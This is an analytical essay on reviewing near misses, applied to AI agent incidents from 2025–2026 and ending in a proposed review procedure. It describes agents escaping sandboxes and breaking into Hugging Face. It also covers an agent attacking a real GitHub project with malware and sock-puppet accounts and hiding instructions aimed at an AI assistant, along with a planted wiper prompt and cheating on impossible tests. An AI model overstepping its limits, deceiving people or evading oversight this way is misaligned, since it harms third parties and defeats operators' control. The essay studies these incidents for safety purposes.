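A stricter version would have the reviewer write down a rating before reading the ending. This would have prevented the supervisors in the Dutch experiment from marking a trainee down for a death. However, people inside an organisation usually know how an incident ended, often before the review begins. A reviewer from another site could work from a file with the ending removed, though she would still guess that something had gone wrong because she had been sent the file.

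Reviewing a near miss is more complicated because the reviewer also needs to know what stopped the harm, which is part of the outcome. She can deal with this by judging the decision before she looks at how people escaped. The order matters only for her judgement of the decision.

### Accountable for the decision or for the result

An organisation can hold people accountable for their results or for how they reached their decisions. A manager judged on results has nothing to explain when a risky launch succeeds. If she is judged on how she decided, she has to show what she knew about the risk and why she accepted it, whatever the outcome. In principle this removes the reward for luck and gives people a reason to examine decisions that turned out well.

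There is little evidence that holding people accountable for their reasoning rather than their results reduces outcome bias. The messages that made NASA staff more critical promoted a general sense of accountability, while Morris and Moore studied accountability to superiors and found it harmful. Neither result shows what happens when people must explain their reasoning and know that a bad outcome alone will not count against them. Pilots would plausibly then have less reason to avoid self-criticism. But a supervisor who promises to judge only the reasoning may judge by the result without meaning to, as the Dutch supervisors did, and pilots would quickly find this out.

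Organisational messages are the only remedy for bias in judging near misses that has been tested on people whose work includes such judgements. Those people were NASA managers and contractors, and they were taking part in a study, not reviewing an incident for their agency. No experiment has tested a remedy in a working review panel. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* found outcome and hindsight bias among physicians, but could not assess whether sitting on a disciplinary committee reduces outcome bias, because only one participant had ever done so.

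### Four million reports

Organisations often respond to missed warnings by asking for more reports. For instance, the US Defense Department has been exploring more effective reporting of near misses because they may share precursors with real mishaps (Nana, Schleeter and colleagues, 2025). But the NASA and hospital studies measured reports or willingness to report, and reports protect people only if someone acts on them.

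Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is the standard example of how collecting reports may not make care safer. It set up a national reporting system in 2003, which had received over 4 million reports by the time *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* was published. The American reporting system for pilots, which began in 1976, had received about 1.25 million. Yet long-term studies found little evidence that care had become safer. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* points out that falls, medication errors, pressure ulcers and surgical complications recur every year in many countries.

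This is weaker evidence against reporting than it looks, because hospitals may also have been treating older and sicker patients, and better detection can hide a real decline in harm. Nobody knows how safe the NHS would have been without the reports. But if 4 million reports had produced a large improvement, somebody would probably have found it.

Incomplete reports are part of the problem. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* cites earlier studies that found reports lacking detail on causes, underlying conditions, effects on the patient and what anyone did afterwards. A reviewer with such a report cannot tell whether a safeguard worked. Complete reports can also go unused. *Designing System Reforms* attributes the lack of learning partly to the absence of any formal process for using incident data to prevent further incidents.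 The radiation department had such a process, in which a committee assigned every problem to a named person. Nurses there said that a written report was the way to get managers to act.

The number of reports cannot be the measure of success, because it may mislead in either direction. *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents* cites research finding that strong management commitment can increase the number of incidents workers report while reducing the number that happen. A company that cut bonuses when reports went up would punish sites that were improving in this way. Paying for each report would bring in more reports, but not necessarily useful ones.

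Even a few reports can be useful if somebody studies them. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, describes how reports confirmed that newborn babies' breathing tubes were accidentally coming out, an uncommon problem that the hospital could then address. The study recommends judging a system by its analysis, the changes it leads to and whether the people who report hear back.

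### Escapes that nobody has to report

One way around the trouble with reports is to record near misses automatically. Georgetown University's account of the airline study describes surveillance data from four American airports, where equipment tracked aircraft and vehicles on the ground for a month. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

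| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Within three seconds of a possible collision | Per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (JFK) | 148,883 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8.3 |

Madsen and colleagues use Atlanta to ask whether many close encounters mean that an airport is dangerous or that its staff are skilled at moving aircraft close together. Georgetown University says near collisions were 31 per cent more common at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but the counts it gives show a slightly lower rate at Atlanta. Memphis stands out, but it had only five events, so its true rate could plausibly be anything from about 10 to about 70 per 100,000.

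Counting more events would not answer this question for Memphis. It would make the rate more precise, but both explanations predict a high rate. The answer depends on what prevented each collision, such as a pilot seeing the other aircraft and braking, or one aircraft happening to turn off first. The equipment recorded 40 such events in the month across all four airports, few enough for someone to examine each one.

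## What stopped the harm in AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Serious incidents involving AI agents are also few enough to examine individually. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes actions such as running commands or sending messages, often for hours without a person approving each step. Of five incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, one ended because of a coding error, one because of a stranger's warning, one because of a victim's alarm system, one because an operator halted the run, and one because the model stopped by itself. In most of them, something had already gone wrong outside the organisation's own systems, so they count as near misses only for the worse harm that could have followed.

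### Amazon Q and the broken instructions

Amazon Q is Amazon Web Services' AI assistant for programmers. In July 2025 an outsider added malicious code to its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, and Amazon released the altered extension as version 1.84.0. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the code instructed the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources.

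According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the code added to the extension changed no customer's system because it contained a syntax error (a slip in the form of the code, such as a missing bracket). *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds that the code did run when the extension started, but the error made its call to the assistant fail. The hazard had therefore reached users' machines, and the syntax error kept it from reaching the tool that could delete their files.

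AWS then revoked the stolen access, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean one. These steps ended the event, but they weren't what prevented the deletions, because users already had the faulty version. AWS also asked users to remove version 1.84.0, since the broken code was still in existing installations.

AWS's first bulletin, on 23 July, was misleading. AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that the issue had not affected end users, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that a reviewer caught the change. Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to state that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. No one had stopped the code's release, but it had failed to do the intended damage.

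The newsletter Last Week in AWS called the outcome "a lucky break" and asked how Amazon could know that no customer had lost anything. The planted instructions recorded deletions in a file on the user's own machine, which Amazon could not see. The objection was a good one until Amazon gave a reason for the lack of damage. The syntax error largely answers it, because code that cannot call the assistant on one machine should fail the same way on the others. Amazon could then make a claim about every installation without inspecting any, which it could not have done by waiting for complaints.

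The error may have been deliberate. According to PC Gamer, the hacker called the code "a wiper designed to be defective", meant as a warning to see whether Amazon would admit to its bad security. The hacker has a motive to say so, since it excuses both the attack and the bug. If the claim is true, the hacker's choice stopped the harm; if not, a mistake did. Amazon controlled neither, and a different intruder could have planted code that worked, so by the variation test Amazon was lucky either way.

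In terms of the warehouse example, this should raise the estimate of *f*, the chance that the release process lets malicious code through. It should hardly lower the estimate of *h*, the chance that such code does damage, because an attacker who wants to destroy files will probably test the code first.

According to the bulletin, the release included the change automatically. The bulletin doesn't give the number of people who installed version 1.84.0 or discuss whether the error was deliberate. The warning seems to have come from outside Amazon. AWS credited security researchers, while Last Week in AWS claims that Amazon acted only because a reporter asked questions.

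### A student, a maintainer and a government test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it was running agents on a simulated computer network, where they had to find protected information. To measure their full ability, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a free program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

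The project's *maintainer*, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the change, and AISI credits a human maintainer with catching it in its summary of the incident. Reuters (2026) found that a bystander had caught it first. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to after being turned down for more than 20 internships. He saw the change to the program, myNetwork, and posted a warning that it contained hidden malware.

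Two other accounts, both controlled by the agent, argued in detail that Demir was wrong and the change was harmless. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked the code with Claude, a chatbot from the company that made the agent's model, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then closed the request "for security reasons".

Demir had also run the code in an isolated environment (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). The security company Socket reports in *UK Cyber Test* that running the code briefly let the agent execute commands inside the container, but that the agent did not get out or obtain any passwords. The container was therefore a safeguard that faced a real challenge. On an unprotected laptop, the same check could have harmed the person doing it.

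AISI ended the test itself on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. Its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents' actions during the test. The alert depended on the agent's use of Tor, which it used because GitHub had restricted some of its traffic. Without that restriction, the agent might have continued for longer.

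### Whose safeguards worked?

In the myNetwork case, a safeguard appears to have worked with Demir's help. The project required a maintainer to approve changes, and the maintainer refused. We don't know whether the maintainer would have refused without Demir, since Reuters could not reach the maintainer and two apparently independent users were arguing for acceptance.

Neither AISI's summary nor the Reuters report gives the time of the maintainer's decision, which matters for the removal test. If Demir had stayed silent, AISI's staff might still have found the malicious request before anyone accepted it, because they discovered it soon after the alert. But stopping the agent would not have withdrawn a request it had already posted, so somebody would have had to warn the maintainer in time.

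Like Andres Freund in the XZ Utils case, Demir was not assigned to look for malicious code. Open projects invite strangers to read proposed changes, so Demir's scrutiny was not purely accidental. But nobody can guarantee that a stranger will look in a given week, or will keep arguing with two confident opponents. If one of those internships had come through, Demir would probably have spent that week on other things.

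For AISI, the event was much closer to a lucky escape. The people who stopped the malicious code in July did not work for AISI, didn't know about the test, and thought they were dealing with a human hacker. AISI had no control in place that would have kept the agent's messages from reaching them. AISI has been fairly frank about this, describing the margin in several cases as "narrow" and dependent on human vigilance. It said it would add finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended, which would replace protections that strangers happened to provide.

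So two organisations may need to record the same event differently. If AISI and the myNetwork project both logged "safeguard worked", a reader could count two successful safeguards when only the project's had worked.

Some harm occurred. The agent deceived real people and used up their time, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what it left behind. AISI reports that some actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances, but it has not identified any resulting real-world harm. According to SC Media, the agent also emailed malicious downloads to two developers and hid instructions in a message meant for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. AISI's summary explains how the malicious code change failed, but not what stopped the emails. A spam filter may have caught them, or the developers may have been wary, and these explanations would support very different expectations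 about future emails.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys) used by its services. The incident was an accident as well as a near miss because it caused real harm.

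Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models and datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. At that point it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data.

A safeguard ended the intrusion. Hugging Face's detection system, which uses a language model to pick out real threats among routine security alerts, exposed it through a combination of signals. Staff then closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But the agents had already had a long time to work. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that a later reconstruction found roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face says that the agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and that it has since changed its alerts so that a serious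 one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, presumably faster than before.

It is less clear what protected the public models. Hugging Face may have removed the agents in time, or the agents may have had no use for tampering. A joint disclosure by Hugging Face and OpenAI attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, which had been working on an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill. As IST recounts, OpenAI described the model as "hyperfocused" on solving that test, and changing other people's models would not have helped it.

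If the second explanation is right, the removal test gives different results for different harms. Without the alarm, the agents might have kept copying internal data, but they would probably have left the public models alone. A saboteur would have targeted those models, possibly with similar access. The clean result for the public models is therefore weak evidence that Hugging Face's safeguards would protect them from sabotage.

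The target mattered too. IST points out that Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI for its own defence, and that similar intrusions could easily have done more damage at organisations with weaker defences. The safeguard that worked belonged to Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not chosen for its defences. On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which model it had been defending against.

IST also reports that OpenAI acknowledged the weakness in its test environment was not new, and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. Those earlier near misses ended harmlessly because the models were less capable or less persistent. These limits gave protection similar to that of the marsh around the fireworks warehouse, but that protection can disappear as soon as a new model is introduced.

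### The training run of 20 September

In the fourth case, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access on 20 September and sent a query to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

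The limit on internet access was a safeguard that failed. Stopping the run was another, provided that OpenAI had arranged beforehand for somebody or something to watch for this. It is unclear what worse harm stopping the run prevented, because a query to a chatbot does little damage in itself. The agent might have gone on to something serious or simply returned to its task, so the removal test has no clear answer.

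A reviewer judging how a run was stopped would want to know how long it took and what prompted it. An automatic alarm that halts a run within seconds is likely to work next time too. An engineer who is alarmed by the log the next morning can also stop the run, but by then an agent with a more harmful plan would have had all night to carry it out.

### Sorting the cases

In the remaining case, Google's Gemini reportedly stopped during a test in May 2026 after identifying its targets as real. This is the only case in which the model itself ended the event.

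| Case | What ended the event | What seems to have stopped worse harm | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | AWS withdrew the release | Chance, or the attacker's choice | Malicious code reached users' machines |
| Gemini, May 2026 | The model stopped | The model's restraint (hard to sort) | A test was directed at real targets |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Its alarm and its staff | A safeguard, perhaps helped by the agents' narrow aim | Agents accessed internal data and credentials |
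| AISI's tests, July 2026 | The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI stopped the runs | The maintainer's review and an outsider's alertness (hard to sort) | Agents deceived real people, and code ran in a container |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | OpenAI stopped the run | A safeguard, if worse harm was coming | The agent contacted an outside service |

Hugging Face is the clearest case of a safeguard working, although it also suffered the most evident harm. Amazon Q is the clearest lucky escape. It did no known damage, so a ranking of these incidents by harm would put it near the bottom, but nothing Amazon had built protected its customers from the planted instructions once the release was out.

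There are far too few cases to estimate how often luck determines the outcome of such events. Organisations also choose what to disclose, and victims can report only the intrusions they notice. An undetected incident that did no visible harm would not be in the table.

### Is a model's restraint a safeguard?

A model's restraint can fit the definition of a safeguard, because developers deliberately train models to avoid unauthorised harm. When a model stops before exceeding its permissions, that training may be the reason.

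AISI had relied on restraint in this way. It had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary for models with *alignment training*, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Its July tests were therefore a challenge to that training. By AISI's counts, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. (The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.)

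The other 34 runs with Mythos 5 should not all count as successes for restraint. In many of them the agent may never have thought of attacking anyone outside the test, in which case they don't show whether its training would have stopped it.

The main objection to counting restraint as a safeguard is that it comes from the same system as the hazard, so it may fail the barrier analysts' test of independence. AISI's follow-up review, published in October 2026, gives some reason to think it fails that test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to the attack on the GitHub project, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but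 the rate of attacks did not fall.

Mythos 5 often classified the attack as harmful and then carried it out. In its written reasoning, it justified this by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated. It never made the opposite mistake of treating simulated targets as real. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning". The pressure to finish the task seems to have affected the judgement that was supposed to limit it. Something similar happened with the Goldsboro bomb, where one violent event set off several safety devices in a row.

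An earlier incident in Anthropic's own tests followed the same course. IST reports that during a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "not okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the environment was staged and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A reviewer who read only the first half of that reasoning might have thought the model was showing restraint.

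### Running the same moment again

Investigators of an AI incident can put the model back at the same point in the record and see what it does, a kind of evidence that investigators at Goldsboro could not have had. Anthropic did this for the GitHub attack, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, while three other models in similar conditions began it in between 0 and 13 per cent.

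These replays come close to an actual variation test. They show that Mythos 5's attack was not a fluke, and that a different model would probably have stopped or done something else. But the replays started from a point that Anthropic chose, with much of the groundwork already in the record, so the 83 per cent is not the chance that a fresh run ends in an attack.

Gemini's single stop could reflect a dependable safeguard or mostly luck, and the same method could distinguish the two. Suppose Google replayed the moment 100 times. If Gemini stopped in 98 of the replays, its restraint would be a safeguard with an *f* of about 2 per cent in that situation. If it stopped in 30, the good result in May would have been mostly luck.

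Even a fairly low failure rate adds up when an agent keeps trying. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models a run as a series of attempts. On each one, the agent may finish the task, stop safely, cause an effect outside its permitted limits, or carry on. Let *e* be the chance per attempt that it causes such an effect, and *g* the chance that it stops safely. If the task can't be completed within the limits and both chances stay constant, the probability that the agent oversteps within *K* attempts is

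*e* / (*e* + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *g*)^*K*].

Suppose *e* is 1 per cent and *g* is 4 per cent, so the model is four times as likely to stop as to overstep. It then oversteps in 8 per cent of runs with a cap of ten attempts, and in 20 per cent of runs with no cap. In ten separate runs without a cap, the chance that at least one oversteps is 89 per cent. The constant chances are a simplification, because real agents change their behaviour as they learn what works. Impossible tasks do occur in practice, though. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond what the task allowed.

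Outside controls can lower *e*. In the example, network controls that blocked nine in ten out-of-bounds actions would cut the 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. Making the model ten times as likely to stop on each attempt would have the same effect, but that model would also give up on many tasks it could have finished. Engineers can also test a network control without having to predict how the next model will reason. OpenAI's experience shows that such controls can fail too, which is a good reason to have both network controls and a model that is likely to stop.

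Operators can make restraint more likely without retraining the model. Bouke describes a benchmark of programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When agents had the option to abort, the cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Part of what looks like a model's character may therefore depend on whether it has an acceptable way to stop. An operator who provides one and checks how often agents use it has a better claim to call restraint a safeguard than one who did not expect it.

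It is reasonable to count a model's restraint as a safeguard if someone has measured how often it fails for that model, with the same instructions and level of access. Even then, it should not count as independent of the hazard, and the measurement no longer applies once the model changes. AISI is stricter about design, advising that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. The two positions are compatible, because a tested but fallible safeguard can still be worth having in addition to containment that does not rely on it.

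Other safeguards were not tested in July. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately, and Kumari reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were switched off for the test. Anthropic may be right about its systems, but the outcome of AISI's test is not evidence either way.

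## How an AI incident review can record what stopped the harm

AISI published enough about its July tests for outsiders to work out which safeguards had been challenged. The laws and public databases that cover AI incidents don't require that much detail. Several leave out events that hurt nobody, and the rest rarely record why nobody was hurt.

### Which escapes count as incidents

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare this definition with others and conclude that it is based mainly on harm that has happened and leaves out near misses. The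 deadline for notifying the authorities also depends on the harm. It is 2 days for disruption of infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists the four kinds of event it defines as a "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or other harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A developer may therefore have to report an event that hurt nobody. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts the same definition.

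No published account reports a death or injury in any of the five incidents of 2025 and 2026, so only the deception clause could plausibly cover them. In AISI's tests the agent deceived strangers on GitHub, but the clause concerns deceiving the developer. The OpenAI training run comes closest to qualifying, because an agent got past one of its developer's controls, but OpenAI would have to report it only if the agent had used deception and the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

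The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts events without harm in a separate category, "AI hazards", defined as events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. The category includes near misses, but also dangers that never came close to hurting anyone. A badly set permission found during a routine check is a hazard, and so is an agent using that permission to delete files that happened to be duplicates.

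The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures and misuse, accepts "near harm" events as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to use this label when an AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but an external factor prevented it. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed usually doesn't count as external. For example, if a robot moves dangerously, the event is a near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

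So the definition here does depend on what stopped the harm, but it distinguishes what is inside the system from what is outside it, not safeguards from chance. In another of the guide's examples, a bank employee intervenes when a customer is about to send money to a scammer with a cloned voice. This would be near harm whether the bank had trained her to question unusual transfers, which would make her a safeguard, or she was off duty and overheard the phone call, which would make the customer lucky. Because editors leave out most events that a built-in safeguard contained, nobody can use the database to estimate how often such safeguards fail, which would require counting their successes too.

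### What reporters have to write down

A developer who reports under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the law on the legal site CounselStack. The insurance publisher IRMI lists the same four items for New York. The other forms are longer. The table follows Sidhu and colleagues' account of the European, OECD and CSET forms. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, which has proposed what a mandatory form should contain.)

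| Definition or form | Does an escape without harm count? | What reporters or editors give on causes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the European Commission's template | Generally not | What went wrong and the likely cause |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Only if the model deceived its developer | Nothing specific |
| OECD | As a hazard | Direct causes and contributing factors, such as misuse or human error |
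| CSET's proposal | Yes | Detailed categories of cause, plus technical data and context |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, unless a built-in safeguard contained it | A description of about 500 characters |

None of these has a specific question about what prevented the harm or kept it from being worse. An editor at the AI Incident Database can mention this in the description, but someone searching the archive for lucky escapes would have to read every entry. The database also uses a set of CSET labels that record whether tangible harm happened or was imminent, but how close the harm came is a poor guide to why it didn't happen. Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, which has a field for safeguards relevant to the incident, where a careful reporter could explain which ones worked.

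The short deadlines are a reasonable excuse for some of this. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, against 15 days in California, and must report once they reasonably believe one has occurred. NASA took eight weeks to open the damaged joint from flight 51-B. A question about what stopped the harm would fit better in a follow-up report, where the European Commission already expects definitive root causes.

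### Attempts that the environment blocked

Bouke examined what people actually publish. His audit covers 22 incidents in which AI agents acted, or tried to act, outside their permitted limits, and 102 evaluations of agents, all from January 2025 to September 2026. He splits the chance that an agent causes an effect outside its limits on a given attempt into two parts:

*e* = *a* × *b*.

Here *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds, and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. A low value of one can hide a high value of the other. In one study that Bouke cites, a model tried prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent. In another, a model tried them in 92 per cent of runs (23 of 25) and succeeded in 12 per cent (three of 25). Judged only by successes, the first model would seem more than three times as dangerous, but the second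 tried more often and its environment blocked more of its attempts.

Of the 102 evaluations, 11 clearly separate blocked attempts from successful ones and 12 do so partly. The other 79 don't, or don't mention the distinction, so they can't show whether a low rate of harm came from the model's restraint or from safeguards that blocked its attempts. Seventy-nine evaluations, not necessarily the same ones, also lump together agents that ran out of attempts and agents that failed.

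In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent caused an effect outside its limits, and 19 involved open internet access from an environment meant to be isolated. These figures don't show what share of attempts get through, because people write incident reports after something has got through. As Bouke points out, the reports leave out the attempts that the environment blocked. The reporting system for pilots has the opposite gap, because it excludes crashes.

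Bouke proposes that an incident report should state:

- whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits
- whether it had a way to stop or ask for help, and whether it used it
- what let the effect through, such as open internet access, an exposed password or a target that shared its name with a real one
- how many agents took part and how they communicated
- when the event happened, when someone detected it and when they disclosed it.

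Nine of the 22 reports don't make clear whether the task was possible, and only one mentions whether the agent had a way to stop. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, the command failed because of a configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A reviewer who knew only that the model had carried on would have blamed it for ignoring its limits.

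The list is a big improvement, but it covers what let the agent out, not what kept the damage small. Bouke's proposed log format for researchers is more detailed and comes closer, because it records whether a monitor ended the run and what detection or recovery followed an escape.

### A proposed review procedure

The procedure proposed below combines Bouke's questions with the distinction between safeguards and chance. There is evidence for parts of it, but no trial has tested the whole procedure.

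1. Reconstruct the sequence of events, and rate the decisions before reading how it ended.
2. List every safeguard between the hazard and the harm, and mark each one as unchallenged, held or failed.
3. Name what ended the event, and who was responsible for it.
4. Apply the removal test and the variation test.
5. State the plausible worst result and roughly how likely it was.
6. Choose the follow-up by what stopped the harm, not by how much harm there was.

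Rating the decisions before revealing the outcome guards against outcome bias, which the Dutch supervisors showed when they scored trainees after learning how the patients fared. The rule suits AI incidents better than most, because logs record an agent's actions in order and a colleague can remove the ending before the reviewer reads the file. The reconstruction should include whether the task was possible. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents shared tips on an improvised message board. No model had ever solved 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there, though such tasks made up only 22 per cent of the test. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. The figure compares tasks rather than attempts, but it suggests that reviewers should look for trouble in impossible tasks.

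The three safeguard labels keep a reviewer from counting a safeguard as reliable just because nothing reached it, as with the shuttle's secondary O-rings on most flights. They also preserve information that most evaluations in Bouke's audit lose. A reviewer should mark "held" only if a log or physical trace shows that the hazard reached the safeguard and the safeguard stopped it.

A review can record what ended the event separately from what prevented the damage, because the two are often different. In the Amazon Q incident, a syntax error had disabled the release before AWS withdrew it. Recording what ended the event also shows which events were found only because a person happened to look. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

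The evidence for the two tests is a set of worked cases such as Goldsboro. The tests separate cases that would be confused under a single label, but nobody has measured whether reviewers who use them reach the same answers. For AI incidents, a developer can sometimes run the variation test as an experiment by replaying the model from the same point, as Anthropic did after the GitHub attack.

Recording the plausible worst result counters the tendency to read a near miss as evidence of resilience, which Tinsley and colleagues found makes people take more risks. Nuclear engineers similarly score a fault by how likely it made core damage, whether or not damage followed. "Plausible" should mean likely enough to expect under the conditions in which the system will run again. Without that limit and a rough probability, the reviewer may only frighten people into unnecessary precautions.

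The follow-up rule has the best argument and the least direct evidence. A lucky escape can be as strong a warning as an accident, as in the warehouse example, but organisations on their own tend to judge events by how they look, as the airlines did. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal version of the same idea. Before releasing a system to the public, developers would have to write a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. They would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument within 24 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a lucky escape if it showed that a safeguard in the argument had failed. But the proposal covers only systems that the public can already use, and three of the five incidents happened in tests or training.

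| What stopped the harm | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| A safeguard, in conditions like those expected next time | Record the success, and find out why the hazard arose |
| A safeguard with help from chance | Fix the weakness that nearly defeated it |
| A reliable circumstance that nobody maintains | Make someone responsible for it, or replace it |
| Chance | Investigate and repair as if the harm had happened |
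| Unknown | Treat as chance until the evidence shows otherwise |

This determines how hard an organisation looks for causes. It doesn't replace the organisation's obligations to people who were hurt or its legal duty to report harm.

### A worked form

In an invented example, a charity sets an AI agent to merge duplicate donor records overnight, but the agent's account cannot change the live database. After several failed attempts, the agent finds an administrator's password in an old script, logs in with it and deletes 40,000 records that it takes for duplicates. In the morning, a clerk notices that donors are missing. The automatic nightly backup has been failing unnoticed for three weeks, but an engineer happened to copy the whole database the previous evening to try out new software. She restores it by 11 o'clock, and the charity loses a morning's work.

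| Entry | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Sequence | Impossible task, repeated refusals, password found, records deleted, loss noticed at 8.40, data restored by 11.00 |
| Decision, rated before the ending | Poor: the agent ran unattended with no way to hand back a task it could not do |
| Account without write access | Held, but the agent then went around it |
| Approval prompt on the agent's own deletions | Unchallenged, because the administrator's account has no prompt |
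| Rule against passwords in scripts | Failed |
| Nightly backup | Failed |
| What ended the event | The agent finished its deletions; a clerk noticed the loss, and an engineer reversed it |
| Removal test | Removing the one safeguard that held would have changed nothing, because the agent got in anyway |
| Variation test | The engineer copied the database by hand twice last year, so on almost any other night there would have been no recent copy |
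| Plausible worst result | Permanent loss of three weeks of donor records, very likely on another night |
| What stopped the harm | Chance |
| Follow-up | Repair the backup and practise restoring from it, change the password, and give the agent a way to stop and report; same urgency as if the data had gone |

If the nightly backup had worked, the clerk's morning would have been the same, and a form that recorded only the harm would have the same entry. But the reviewer would mark the backup as held, and the charity could leave it alone and focus on the password and the agent.

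The engineer deserves thanks, but the charity should not record her copy as a safeguard. If it wants to rely on copies like hers, it has to assign someone to make them.

### When reviewers disagree about what might have happened

Both tests depend on judgements about events that did not occur, and reviewers will sometimes disagree. Bouke's audit included a similar judgement about whether an agent could have finished its task within its limits, and a second reader working from the same sources gave the same answer for only 55 per cent of the incidents. The two readers agreed more often, for 77 per cent of the incidents, on whether the agent stopped.

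In almost all the disagreements about the task, one reader gave a definite answer by inferring something the report did not state, and the other answered "unknown". That is easier to fix than two confident and opposite answers. After similar trouble with the question about stopping, Bouke made a rule that readers could answer "no" only if the report said the agent carried on. If the report didn't say, the answer was "unknown". A review form can use the same rule and require a log entry or document for every answer.

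Rating incidents by harm would not avoid disagreement either. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is tiny, but it is hard to argue that rating severity is more objective than judging why harm was avoided.

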